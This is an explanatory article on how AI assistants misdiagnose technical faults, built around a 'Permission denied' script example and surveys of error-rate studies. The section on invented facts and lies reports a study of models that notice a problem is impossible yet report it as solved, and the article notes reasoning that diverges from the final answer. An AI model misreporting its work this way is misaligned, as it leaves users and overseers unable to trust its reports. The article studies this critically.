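# Misdiagnosis in technical troubleshooting advice from language-model assistants, and the role of their stated reasoning

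## What is a fluent but partly wrong troubleshooting answer?

People with computer problems now often paste the error message into a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The reply usually names a cause, explains it and gives a few commands to type. A misdiagnosis is a reply that names the wrong cause. These errors are hard to spot and count because the reply can still be well written and mostly true, and its commands sometimes work.

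A constructed example will serve for the vocabulary. A user types `./deploy.sh` to start a script, a text file of commands, that puts a new version of a website online. Instead of starting, it leaves one line on the screen:

`bash: ./deploy.sh: Permission denied`

(Bash is the program that reads what the user types.) The user pastes this line and the script into an assistant. Without hedging, the assistant blames a quoting mistake on line 12, supplies a corrected line, and adds that the user should run `chmod +x deploy.sh`, which marks the file as executable. The user does all this and gets the same message. The file was already executable, and a quoting mistake could not have produced this message. The actual cause is that deploy.sh is on a disk that an administrator mounted (attached to the system) with the option noexec, which forbids running programs directly from that disk.

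The noexec setting is common on /tmp, the directory for temporary files. For example, *Mounting partitions the right way*, part of a security manual for Debian Linux, includes it in a sample configuration.

### Symptom, cause, diagnosis, test

The *symptom* is what the user observes, here the message "Permission denied" and a script that will not start. Linux starts programs through a system call named execve, and bash prints this message when that call returns the error code EACCES. The Linux manual's *execve(2)* page has four entries under that code. The user may lack permission to search a directory on the way to the file, the file may not be a regular file, the file may lack execute permission, or the filesystem may be mounted with the noexec option. The first three can also apply to the script's interpreter, the program named in its first line. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure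 as a Process*, also start from the observation that one symptom can have many causes when they look for the causes of failed runs by coding agents.

The *root cause* is the condition whose removal makes the symptom go away and stay away. In *Scientific Debugging*, the computer scientist Zeller establishes a cause by showing that the failure occurs with the condition in place and does not occur without it. For deploy.sh, that would mean remounting the disk without noexec and watching the script start, then restoring the option and watching it fail. If the file had also lacked its execute permission, removing either obstacle alone would have left the output unchanged, and a correct answer would have had to name both. It can also be unclear how far back to trace the cause. Somebody chose noexec, perhaps for good reasons, and the sensible remedy may be to move the script and leave the disk alone.

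A *diagnosis* is the claim an answer makes about the root cause. Zeller uses the word more strictly, for a hypothesis that explains the earlier observations and has survived attempts to refute it. Here it also covers untested claims, because assistants' claims are mostly untested. A *misdiagnosis* is a diagnosis that names the wrong root cause, even if the proposed *fix*, the action meant to remove the symptom, happens to work. One common form is to blame whatever reported the problem. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models diagnosing cloud failures, calls this "confused provenance", as when a web service logs an error that occurred in a downstream service and the model names the web service as the cause. The deploy.sh answer makes the same kind of mistake, since the message mentions a file and the answer places the cause inside that file.

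The user needed a *discriminating test*, a check whose result differs depending on which candidate cause is the true one. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from the company's handbook for engineers who keep large systems running, describes the ideal test as one that rules one group of hypotheses in and another out. The Linux manual's *mount(8)* page gives a suitable command, `findmnt -o TARGET,VFS-OPTIONS,FS-OPTIONS`, which lists every mounted disk with its options. If noexec appears beside the disk that holds deploy.sh, that option alone is enough to explain the refusal. If it does not appear, the user can rule it out. Starting the script with `bash deploy.sh` is a poor way to distinguish the causes because it succeeds both when the disk carries noexec and when the file lacks execute permission.

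The assistant's answer skipped this step and assumed that the disk allows programs to run. This was a *false premise*, an unchecked and wrong assumption about the task or the machine. An assistant that only chats would have had to ask the user for the output of `findmnt`, but an *agent*, a language model that runs commands or uses other tools and reads the results, could have run the command itself.

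### Partly wrong

A *partly wrong answer* mixes correct statements or steps with at least one that is false or does not address the root cause. Little in the deploy.sh answer is false, but the user needed the false statement to be correct. `chmod +x` works as described, a missing execute permission often causes this message, and the new line 12 may well be better style.

Real answers fail in the same way. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) compares ChatGPT's answers, generated by the now outdated GPT-3.5, with those of human programmers on the forum Stack Overflow. One ChatGPT answer, printed in full, concerns a beginner's program that asked for a position in a list of ten numbers and stored a value there. The program was supposed to quit if the position was out of range, but it crashed. The first of its two checks accepted a position if it was at least 0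 *or* below 10, which is true of every number, so the program wrote outside the list. ChatGPT's answer placed the error in the second check, which made the program quit and was correct. It advised changing "or" to "and" there, so that the program would quit only for a position both below 0 and at least 10, and even included the remark that no such number exists. The answer had the right kind of mistake (an "or" that should have been an "and") but on the wrong line. If the beginner had followed the advice, the program would still have crashed, and it would no longer have been able to quit when a position was out of range.

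An answer can also name the right cause but give faulty support for it. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) graded models separately on the root cause, the type of cause and the evidence they cited. Claude Opus 4.7 named the correct root cause in all 90 runs, but three runs did not get full marks because the model also cited notes about healthy machines, which it had used to rule those machines out. That standard is harsh, since a user would hardly have minded the extra citations. Whether an answer counts as partly wrong depends a good deal on how much of it the grader checks.

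### A working fix under a wrong diagnosis

Diagnosis and fix can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | The fix works | The fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Right diagnosis** (noexec) | The user moves the script to a disk that allows execution, and it starts. | The user adds the option `exec` but leaves `noexec` standing after it. The last option wins, and the message returns. |
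| **Wrong diagnosis** (quoting) | The user corrects line 12 and starts the script with `bash deploy.sh`. It runs. | The user corrects line 12 and runs `chmod +x`. The message returns. |

The troublesome case is a wrong diagnosis with a working fix. Suppose the assistant had ended its answer with "now run `bash deploy.sh`", as assistants often do. The script would have started, but not because of the quotation marks. When a user on an Alpine Linux mailing list was confused by the behaviour of noexec, another member explained that the system starts the shell, which it may execute, and the shell needs only read permission to work through the script. The user in the example would have no way of seeing this, because they would have applied the correction and the new command together, the error message would have disappeared, and the explanation on the screen would have been about quotation marks.

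The disk is still mounted with noexec, so a nightly job that calls `./deploy.sh` directly will keep failing. If the script directly starts a helper program from the same disk, that step will fail too. By default, Bash continues to the next command after a failure, so the script may switch off the old website without having put the new one in place. The user has also learned a false rule about what "Permission denied" means and will apply it next time.

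*Introduction to Debugging*, in Zeller's online textbook The Debugging Book, gives two conditions that a diagnosis must meet before anyone changes code. It must show causality, meaning how the failure came about, and incorrectness, meaning why the thing blamed is wrong. Someone who finds a flaw without checking that it is connected to the failure may repair something irrelevant, as happened with line 12. If a change makes the failure vanish and nobody knows why, it may have treated only the symptom, as with `bash deploy.sh`. The textbook gives a deliberately silly example of this second error, in which a function that strips formatting from web pages mishandles one particular input, and the "fix" tests for exactly that input and returns the expected output. The failing test now passes, but nearly every similar input still comes out wrong.

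The upper right cell also matters because a diagnosis can be right even when the fix fails. A user who correctly suspects noexec, but sees the message return because two words in a configuration file are in the wrong order, may well drop the correct diagnosis and go back to the quotation marks.

### Where the text of an answer comes from

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a passage. To answer a question, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the passage and predicts again. The procedure does not run the user's script or inspect the user's disk. Kabir and colleagues attributed some of the errors they saw from GPT-3.5 to this procedure, such as a loop that kept lowering a variable until the program divided by zero.

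Developers then have people compare answers, and train the model further towards the sort they favour. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this is the likely reason assistants rarely give a bare answer: psychologists have found that people favour longer, more detailed explanations, and the models have learned to produce them. An orderly explanation is therefore normal, and the deploy.sh answer would have come with one whatever cause it named.

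Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out their working, or *thinking text*, before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems with checkable solutions, rewarding attempts that reach the correct one. Chat products often hide the thinking text or show a summary. The *explanation* is the justification the user reads in the answer. Together, the thinking text and the explanation make up a model's *stated reasoning*, but they can differ a great deal. In the deploy.sh case, the model might have listed noexec as a possibility in its thinking text and dropped it because the user had pasted a script and scripts usually have bugs, then mentioned only quotation marks in its explanation.

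### Two kinds of reliance

A model's advice may or may not depend on its stated reasoning. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning is *load-bearing* if changing a step changes the answer. To test this in the deploy.sh case, one could replace "the disk allows execution" with "the disk carries noexec" in the thinking text and let the model continue from there. If it still recommends new quotation marks, that step was not load-bearing. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a small model's final answer departed from its own written analysis in 68% of runs.

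The reader may also depend on the reasoning to judge whether the advice is good. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a description of why the answer is correct, which need not describe how the model arrived at it. In their experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Accepting an assistant's wrong answer is called *overreliance*. Similarly, an assistant's stated confidence helps the reader only if the assistant has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct.

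Whether a model relied on its written steps and whether a reader can rely on them are separate questions. A model may follow its steps closely from a false premise to the wrong cause, which gives the reader an accurate record of a mistake. It may also find the right cause in a way it doesn't write down, then add a textbook justification that the reader can still usefully check against the machine.

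### Invented facts, lies and gaps

Misdiagnosis differs from "hallucination", the invented facts that most people associate with language models. If the assistant had recommended `chmod --ignore-mount`, an option that does not exist, the user could have caught the error by checking the manual. But the answer described `chmod +x` correctly, so looking up the command would not reveal that the diagnosis was wrong. Kabir and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of error in their catalogue. Factual errors included fabricated links and false claims about what software does, while conceptual errors came from misunderstanding the question. Conceptual errors were more common (54% against 36%), and some answers contained both. Kabir and colleagues also argued that existing remedies for hallucination address only factual errors.

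A misdiagnosis need only be false, whereas a lie is a claim the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. The distinction has some practical use, because a model's output can show that it had the right information and reported something different. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) documents models that notice a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. The equivalent for deploy.sh would be thinking text that identifies noexec as the cause, followed by an answer that attributes the failure to line 12. Better diagnosis would not prevent that error, because the model diagnosed the problem correctly and then misreported it. Whether this is a lie depends on intent, which the text alone does not establish.

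An answer can also be correct but incomplete. "Check whether the file has execute permission" is sound advice even though it leaves out noexec. Kabir and colleagues graded comprehensiveness separately from correctness for this reason. But someone who relies on an incomplete text can still misdiagnose a problem, and this happened before there were assistants. Speyer's (2021) bug report about the Linux manual, *execve(2) omits EACCES due to capabilities*, described a program that would not start inside a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine. The program file had a special privilege that the container did not support, and the manual's list of reasons for the error left out this cause. Speyer had trusted the list and spent a great deal of effort looking for a missing interpreter or a noexec mount instead.

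## How does an assistant come to blame the wrong cause?

Speyer blamed the wrong cause because the manual's list of possible causes left out the true one. Any diagnosis carries this risk, because it involves reasoning back from a symptom to a cause. Whoever makes the diagnosis has to list the possible causes, judge how likely each was to begin with, and judge how well each fits what the user has seen. A language model can make a mistake at any of these steps, and the deploy.sh example is small enough to show where.

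### Why line 12 was never a candidate

GNU's *Command Search and Execution*, a page of the Bash manual, describes what happens when a user types `./deploy.sh`. Because the name contains a slash, Bash skips its usual search for a program and uses the execve call to have the operating system start that exact file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then checks the path, the file and the disk, and refuses if any of the four EACCES conditions holds. Bash can also open the file itself and run it as a series of commands, but it does this only if the kernel rejected the file's format, which the Linux manual lists under a separate error code, ENOEXEC. If the kernel refused for lack of permission, Bash prints the message and waits for the next command.

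At that moment nothing has parsed the script's commands, so a quoting mistake on line 12 cannot have produced this message, though the line may well contain one.

Line 1 is a partial exception, because the kernel reads it to find the interpreter. If the user lacks permission to execute that interpreter, the result is again "Permission denied". If the interpreter does not exist, the error code is ENOENT, which usually appears as "No such file or directory". That message is confusing when the script itself exists. Shell-Tips, a website about the command line, lists Windows line endings as one cause of the message.

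A real version of the example occurs on Google's ChromeOS, which mounts almost every writable disk with noexec. In The Chromium Projects' *Shell scripts & noexec mounts*, an administrator writes a correct two-line script, saves it under /var and runs `chmod a+rx` on it. Running the script directly gives "Permission denied", but `sh /var/test.sh` prints "hi". The page also comes close to the proof Zeller asks for, because it shows that a small program copied to /var fails to start, then starts after the administrator remounts /var with execution allowed.

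A failure inside the script looks different. Suppose the user had seen this:

`./deploy.sh: line 12: cd: /srv/site: Permission denied`

The last two words are the same, but here Bash had started the script and reached line 12, where the command `cd` could not enter a directory. Debian's *errors.right*, a file of expected output for testing Bash, contains many messages in this form, such as "./errors.tests: line 188: cd: /bin/sh: Not a directory". In GNU Bash's *error.c*, the function that begins an error message can add a line number only when the shell is not interactive, as when Bash is running a script rather than taking commands from a keyboard. An unclosed quotation mark in a script would also have produced a message with a line number, which the user's message did not have.

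The line number in a Bash error message refers to the script Bash is running at the time. If line 7 of a script called nightly.sh starts deploy.sh and the kernel returns an error, the message begins `./nightly.sh: line 7:`. An assistant given only deploy.sh could easily change line 7 of that script, which is unrelated to the error.

### Weighing the causes that remain

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for choosing among the other candidates. Write $C_i$ for a candidate cause and $E$ for a new piece of evidence. The probability of the cause after the evidence is

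$$P(C_i \mid E) = \frac{P(C_i)\,P(E \mid C_i)}{\sum_j P(C_j)\,P(E \mid C_j)}$$

To find how probable each cause is given the evidence (its posterior), we multiply how likely the cause was beforehand (its prior) by how likely the evidence would be if that cause were the true one. We then divide each product by the sum of the products for all candidates, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

The numbers below are invented. Before the user tries a fix, the probability that the cause is a missing execute permission is 0.80, a noexec mount 0.15, and anything else 0.05. The user runs `chmod +x deploy.sh` and the message returns. If the permission had been missing, the probability of the message returning would be low, say 0.02, to allow for slips such as running the command on another copy of the file. Under the other causes, `chmod +x` doesn't fix the problem, so the message returns with probability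 1.

| Candidate cause | Prior | Probability that the message returns | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing execute permission | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 7% |
| noexec mount | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 69% |
| Something else | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 23% |

Once `chmod +x` has failed, the cause that was most likely at first becomes the least likely. Recommending the command first was sensible, because an assistant that did so would be right four times out of five. The mistake would be to keep recommending variants of it after it had failed.

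The table omits the quoting mistake because such a mistake has zero probability of producing this message. Its posterior probability is therefore zero whatever its prior, even though a model might reasonably think that many scripts contain quoting mistakes.

The priors depend on the machine. *OL08-00-010590*, a security rule for Oracle Linux 8, requires noexec on every file system that holds users' home directories. On a machine that follows such a rule, the priors might be 50% for a missing permission and 45% for noexec. The same failed command would then raise the probability of noexec to 88%. An assistant that does not know the kind of machine cannot know which priors to use.

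The calculation also doesn't test whether the list of causes is complete. It divides probability only among the causes someone thought of, so the row for "something else" is needed to cover the rest, which would have included Speyer's container problem.

### What each check separates

Trying a fix can provide evidence, but it changes the machine, whereas `ls -l deploy.sh` only reads the file's permissions. It prints them as a string such as `-rwxr-xr-x`, in which each `x` grants execute permission to the owner, the group or everyone else. If the user had run it first and seen that they had execute permission, they could have ruled out a missing permission immediately, leaving a 75% probability for noexec and 25% for all other causes. This would have been slightly more informative than the failed `chmod +x`.

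The table assumes that exactly one thing is wrong.

| Check | Execute permission missing | noexec mount | Unclosed quotation mark on line 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -l deploy.sh` | no `x` for this user | `x` present | `x` present |
| `findmnt` with its options columns | no noexec on this disk | noexec on this disk | no noexec on this disk |
| `bash -n deploy.sh` | no output | no output | syntax error with a line number |
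| `bash deploy.sh` | script runs | script runs | syntax error with a line number |

`bash -n` makes Bash read the script without running it, so it tests the assistant's diagnosis directly. It catches only syntax errors. A variable missing its quotation marks is still valid syntax, but it can cause trouble later if a file name contains a space.

`bash deploy.sh` succeeds under both permission causes because Bash only has to read the file. Both causes therefore get a factor of 1 in the formula, and the odds between them stay at 0.80 to 0.15. The command does reveal a missing *read* permission. In the Alpine Linux thread, a second user who tried the equivalent command got "can't open" and "Permission denied", and the helper asked whether that user could read the file. On ChromeOS, the command would also have identified noexec, because The Chromium Projects' modified shells check where a script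 is stored and print "Refusing to exec".

Exit statuses, the numbers a shell records when a command ends, are a coarser check. According to *Command Execution*, the manual page for Zsh, another common shell, 127 means that the search for a command failed and 126 means that the system would not execute the file. From a status of 126, the user would know that the file was found, but not whether the cause was a missing permission or a noexec mount, since both produce it.

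### Matching a familiar message to its commonest cause

A model learns from text in which "Permission denied" and `chmod +x` appear together very often. Choosing the fix that usually accompanies an error message is a passable substitute for a prior over causes. The diagnosis goes wrong when the model doesn't also check whether the evidence would look any different if the cause were something else.

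In *Inside the Unified Log 7* (2025), published on his Mac website The Eclectic Light Company, Howard Oakley describes a reader's Clock app that opened but left some of its views empty. Claude received an extract from the system log, and its "Complete Analysis of the Problem" picked out a "Critical Error at Launch", an entry containing the word "error" and the phrase "Invalid argument". Claude did not mention that the log recorded a successful launch about two milliseconds later. Oakley then checked the log of a Mac on which the Clock app worked perfectly, and found every entry that Claude had treated as diagnostic there too.

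Log entries that are equally likely on faulty and healthy machines should not have made any cause seem more probable. Claude nevertheless proposed several causes based on them, and its recommendations included resetting the app's permissions with a command that turned out to do nothing. In a follow-up, The Eclectic Light Company's *Inside the Unified Log 8* (2025), Oakley used the episode to show why a log may be a poor place to find the cause of an error. The true cause of the empty views was never found, so Oakley showed that the diagnosis was unsupported, not that it was wrong. One of the causes Claude proposed, a bug in macOS, may have been close to correct.

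Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, come closest to measuring this kind of bias. They took the installation instructions of 323 software projects and had two language models insert realistic errors, such as a missing package, a mistyped command or a wrong file path, which yielded 4,201 faulty sets of instructions after checking. The five main types of error were about equally common, yet most of the models they tested reported too many dependency errors, which are problems with other software that a project needs. Most programmers would probably also guess a missing package first.

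The models also reported too many errors. Without tools, GPT-4.1 caught 90.6% of the error types present, but only 33.4% of the types it reported were correct. A user who followed such a list would spend most of their time on faults that did not exist. The study tested 2025 models on errors in written instructions, so it shows that they favoured familiar categories, but not how often an assistant blames a script for a fault in the machine.

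### Looking where the text is

The user in the example pasted a script dozens of lines long and one line of error message. The mount options appear nowhere in the conversation. Almost any script contains something a careful reader would change, so a model that looks for a flaw in the pasted text will usually find one.

*RepoDebug* (2025) gave models faulty code with a prompt that asked whether it contained errors, of what type and on which lines. The models tended to report more errors than the code contained. They were also worse at locating errors than at writing plausible corrections. The deploy.sh answer, which supplied a plausible new line 12, fits this pattern. The prompt invited fault-finding, as does a user who pastes a script and asks what is wrong with it.

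In a related result, Kuang and colleagues found that their models detected mistakes in commands and syntax better than wrong file paths. A reader can spot a malformed command from its text alone, but has to know which files exist to spot a wrong path. Kuang and colleagues point out that finding path errors often takes an understanding of the whole project and some interaction with the environment.

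Even an agent that can inspect the machine might not do so. Zhao and colleagues describe one that inferred it lacked permission without checking the context it was running in.

Stronger evidence comes from removing information on purpose. *Holmes* (2026) presents a system of agents that diagnoses crashes in mobile apps, and tests it with one source of evidence removed at a time. In each variant, the model still produced a diagnosis from the evidence that remained. Without the logs recorded while the app was running, the system fell back on "static guessing based on code". Without evidence about the app's other threads (strands of work that a program carries out at the same time), it blamed the thread that had crashed and missed the one that caused the crash. With only the code named in the crash report, it found the root cause in just 44 of 73 crashes, because it could not trace errors further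 upstream.

A model can have the relevant evidence and still not use it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 runs in which agents looked for the causes of failures in large online systems made up of many small services. In unsuccessful runs, agents more often investigated services that the fault had not affected, or retrieved the decisive evidence but did not use it.

### Outdated knowledge

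Old troubleshooting advice stays online after the software it describes has changed. In December 2025, Oakley tested Google's AI, which answers above the ordinary search results, with five questions that Mac users ask fairly often but that contain a catch. The Eclectic Light Company's *How good is AI at solving Mac problems?* describes the replies.

The worst answer was to "How to reset home permissions on mac". Every file in a user's home folder has permissions, and resetting them all was once a popular fix for various problems. On current systems, Oakley writes, "We no longer reset or repair permissions." The question was therefore based on an outdated diagnosis, and a good helper would have asked what had gone wrong. Google's AI instead told the user to hold Command and R while starting the Mac to enter Recovery, a separate mode for repairs. The next steps were to open Terminal, the window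 for typed commands, type `resetpassword`, and press a button labelled "Reset Home Directory Permissions and ACLs".

Nearly every step was wrong for a current Mac. Macs with Apple's own processors do not enter Recovery with Command and R. The command `resetpassword` opens an assistant for people who have forgotten their password, which does not deal with file permissions or have the button the answer described. The answer also mentioned another tool, `repairHomePermissions`, but only as a secondary option, and told the user to reinstall macOS after using it.

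Oakley concluded that the AI had made up the button. The button may instead be obsolete, since the support text the answer linked to dated from 2011. If the advice came from an old page in the search results, a model with more recent training could still repeat it as long as it relied on the same page.

Google's AI came closer to a typical misdiagnosis when asked about running an unsigned app. A signature is a cryptographic seal on a program, and Macs with Apple's processors won't run code without one. The AI blamed Gatekeeper, a separate check on apps, and ended by recommending a command that turns it off. The command would remove a protection against malicious software, and the unsigned app still wouldn't run.

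The other three answers started well and then drifted:

- Asked how to shrink the storage category "System Data", the AI sent the user to a settings panel that has moved, and suggested deleting unused apps, which do not count towards that category.
- Asked how to identify clone files, which share their data on the disk, it gave methods for finding ordinary duplicates.
- Asked how to remove a hidden tag that can stop a file from opening, it noted correctly that macOS often protects the tag, then recommended a command that ignores the protection. A later suggestion, to run the command from Recovery, should work if the user can find the file there.

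One expert ran these tests on one product, with questions picked to expose weaknesses, and Oakley warns that the same wording will produce a different answer next time. The tests show how such errors come about, but not how often. In October 2026, The Eclectic Light Company reported on a newer round that put three challenging questions to four help systems, including Google's, and concluded that "Some did surprisingly well."

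Others have also reported outdated advice from chatbots. The presenter of MacMost's video *Why AI Can't Replace Tech Help (Yet)* asked ChatGPT how to fit more into Control Center, the Mac's panel of quick settings. ChatGPT missed that the latest macOS lets users add a second one, presumably because most writing about the panel predates that feature. A commenter on TidBITS's *How Siri Could Become the Mac’s New Help System* observed that chatbots often cannot tell which version a user has, and so recommend controls that no longer exist. Monge IT Consulting's *When to Trust AI Tech Answers (And When to Call Us)* (2026) lists resetting permissions among the outdated fixes that chatbots still confidently suggest, though the firm sells IT support and so has a commercial interest in such criticism.

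### A preference for typed commands

Oakley's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* (The Eclectic Light Company, March 2026) discusses another habit of AI assistants. They tend to give Mac users Terminal commands, while human helpers usually recommend a graphical app. Oakley suggests that this is because language models learn from text, and people find it hard to describe the use of graphical apps in words and increasingly show it in videos. This explanation is plausible but conjectural. A command also fits into a chat reply more easily than directions through menus, and for deploy.sh a few typed commands are the best tests.

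A command looks like a test even when its output cannot distinguish one explanation from another. Oakley's example was ChatGPT's advice on finding out whether a Mac has ever had malware. All five of its procedures were Terminal commands, and by Oakley's account none did what ChatGPT claimed. One searched the past 365 days of the system log for signs that macOS had removed malware, and ChatGPT said that if nothing printed, macOS had removed none in the last year. But the log does not go back that far. On 10 March, the full records on one of Oakley's Macs went back only to 6 March. If macOS had removed malware the previous summer, the command would have printed nothing, just as it would on a Mac that had never had any.

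Another command was supposed to confirm that the Mac's malware definitions were up to date. On an older Mac, it printed 6,528 lines containing the names of updates but no dates or version numbers.

### Facts the assistant did not ask for

Much of this would matter less if assistants asked questions. Asking "Which disk is the script on?" would have changed the deploy.sh answer, and so would "What are you trying to fix?" for the one about home permissions. Oakley says that humans are far more willing to admit ignorance and ask a follow-up question.

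Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, measured how asking the user questions affects the accuracy of a diagnosis. They used 100 solved cases of mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults from technical forums. A second model played the user and answered questions from what the original poster had revealed before the solution appeared. An automatic grader scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how close it was to the reported cause, giving about 75 for the right subsystem and 100 for the right part and failure.

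| Method, all with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.3 | 0 |
| Compare rival explanations, then answer | 67.5 | 0 |
| Compare rival explanations and ask questions | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Marozzo and Liò's full method | 79.2 | 5.2 |

Thinking harder about the same description gained only 0.2 points, while asking questions gained about five more. The exact differences deserve little weight, because the margins of error overlap and none of the cases concerned software. But the pattern makes sense, because a model cannot use reasoning to recover a fact that would distinguish two causes if the description leaves it out.

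Marozzo and Liò's running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start but runs normally once it is going. A faulty pressure switch is the obvious suspect. The owner may already know whether the motor is silent or hums during a failed start, and a hum makes it less likely that the motor is getting no power. The full method looks for such questions by comparing rival causes. It also gives each cause a weight and updates it with a formula of the same form as Bayes' rule, though Marozzo and Liò stress that the weights are rough measures of plausibility, not true probabilities.

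The updates are deliberately small, so that one answer cannot overturn everything. A single observation can favour one cause over another by at most a factor of two. In the deploy.sh calculation, the failed `chmod +x` favoured noexec over a missing permission by a factor of 50. Under Marozzo and Liò's limit, the missing permission would still lead by 67% to 25% after the command had failed. The limit is sensible when users misremember things, but it gives decisive evidence too little weight. In practice the weights mattered little, since the score fell only to 78.5 without the updates.

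Listing the right cause was not enough either. Always picking the best candidate that the full method recorded in each case would have given an average of 89.2, ten points above its actual average. Some of that gap may reflect facts that no question uncovered.

Users also supply incorrect information. MacMost's presenter told ChatGPT that there is no way to show the time in the Dock, the row of icons on a Mac's screen, and asked where else it could appear. ChatGPT listed other places and never mentioned that the Clock app's icon in the Dock shows the time. The presenter concedes that human helpers accept false premises too. Marozzo and Liò tested how false premises affect their own method by adding a plausible but wrong guess about the cause to ten of their cases. Although the method treats a user's guess as one more hypothesis to check, it still adopted the wrong guess in two of the ten.

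## How often is the advice wrong?

Researchers have put real technical questions to assistants and graded the replies. The error rates range from under 5% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions chosen and in what graders counted as an error. Few of these studies grade the diagnosis separately, so most of the figures combine misdiagnosis with other faults.

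### One false statement is enough

On the strictest standard, an answer is wrong if anything in it is false. Kabir and colleagues applied this standard to ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions, 172 of them requests for help with debugging. They pasted each question into a new chat with the free 2023 version. Two of the researchers practised labelling small batches until they largely agreed, and checked the answers sentence by sentence against documentation and the human answer that the original poster had accepted.

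The study found an error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The error rate was 55% for debugging questions, but the difference between types of question was not statistically significant. The question's popularity mattered more, with errors in 45% of answers to the most-viewed questions and 58% of answers to the least-viewed.

Wrong logic accounted for 48% of the errors in code, wrong uses of a function or library for 39%, incomplete code for 11%, and wrong syntax for 2%. A reader who checks only the syntax of a suggested script will therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

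Kabir and colleagues also report that in many debugging answers, ChatGPT fixed one part of the user's code when the fault was in another. They don't say how many, though that number would have been the closest the study came to a count of misdiagnoses. In one case, file upload didn't work on a user's web page. ChatGPT suggested several remedies, such as changing how the page set the file's path. The human answer was to give the upload field a suitable id, the name the rest of the page's code uses to refer to it.

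The 52% includes answers in which the researchers marked most of the text as incorrect and others in which they marked only a few lines. A user could have followed some of the latter without harm.

Newer models have a similar error rate when judged by a similar standard. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about existing code and found false statements in 58.3% of responses on average. The best scores were 69.29% for Grok 4, 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 67.8% for GPT-5, and most of the points came from partial credit. Even the best models gave completely correct answers in every trial to at most two of the 15 questions.

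These questions are about how working code behaves, not why something is broken, but an answer to one of them relied on a false premise. A C++ program can look up an entry in a table with `at` or with square brackets. If the entry is missing, `at` raises an error, while the brackets create a new entry without raising one. The question was whether the choice mattered in one function. The entry is never missing in that program, so the answer lost two of the seven available points for presenting missing entries as an important consideration. The general rule about missing entries is true, as was the deploy.sh answer's description of `chmod +x`, but it doesn't apply there.

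Mohammed and colleagues spent an average of 12 hours per question writing a marking scheme that could catch this, which helps explain why there are only 15 questions.

### Twelve programmers as judges

Kabir and colleagues also tested whether people notice the errors. They showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, two answers to each question, one from ChatGPT and one from a human, without saying which was which. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They could search the web and run code, but could not look the questions up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

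The participants failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That 77% partly reflects the mix of answers they were shown, since five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong and somebody choosing at random would also have picked mostly wrong ones.

Seven participants blamed their mistakes on ChatGPT's thorough and apparently logical explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but a study of 12 people would detect only a strong one. The 39% figure is also rough, but it comes from people who knew they were supposed to judge correctness and had the tools to do it.

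### Good enough to stop searching

A more forgiving standard is whether the user could proceed without more help. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) used a language model to score answers from 0 to 3. To pass, an answer needed at least a 2, which meant it was accurate and covered the main points well enough to meet that standard. An answer with some correct information but significant inaccuracies got a 1 and failed.

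The main test has 925 questions from 2018 to 2023, drawn from Stack Overflow and related forums such as Ask Ubuntu and Super User. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the comparison, gave acceptable answers to 95.5% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 76.5%. These models are now outdated, but 95.5% is surprisingly high given that Kabir and colleagues found a 52% error rate about a year earlier.

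Improvements in the models explain part of this, and the selection of questions probably helped too. Shah and colleagues kept only questions with an accepted answer that at least one other user had voted for, and removed any with images or links in the question or answer. Somebody had therefore solved each problem from text alone. A post that leaves out the decisive fact, like the deploy.sh one, is less likely to get an accepted answer. Many of the questions and their solutions had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

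### Conversations about a real project

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; last revised January 2026) comes closer to an actual support conversation. It contains 3,286 questions that users had asked the maintainers of 214 software projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. A language model filtered the threads for specific technical problems that someone other than the user had solved and the user had confirmed as solved.

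The model being tested plays the maintainer, while a second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions based on similar replies in real threads. The conversation ends when the simulated user has what they need or when it reaches a length limit. If the problem depends on the environment, the benchmark supplies a container with the project and its dependencies so that recommended configurations can be tested.

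A third model then judges the answer against a list of *satisfaction conditions*, short statements of what the user needed, which a model had extracted from the original thread. For example, one user wanted to watch a camera's video stream even though the player did not support the camera's audio format, and one condition was confirmation that the video would play anyway. An answer is correct if it is fully accurate and meets every condition. It is partially correct if it has minor flaws or meets only some of the conditions, and incorrect if it has major errors or the build fails.

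Kim, Garg and colleagues tested six models on questions about projects that date from after the models' training. The models gave fully correct answers to between 7.22% and 16.49% of the questions, which the paper contrasts with the 70–83% that models achieve on questions in the style of Stack Overflow.

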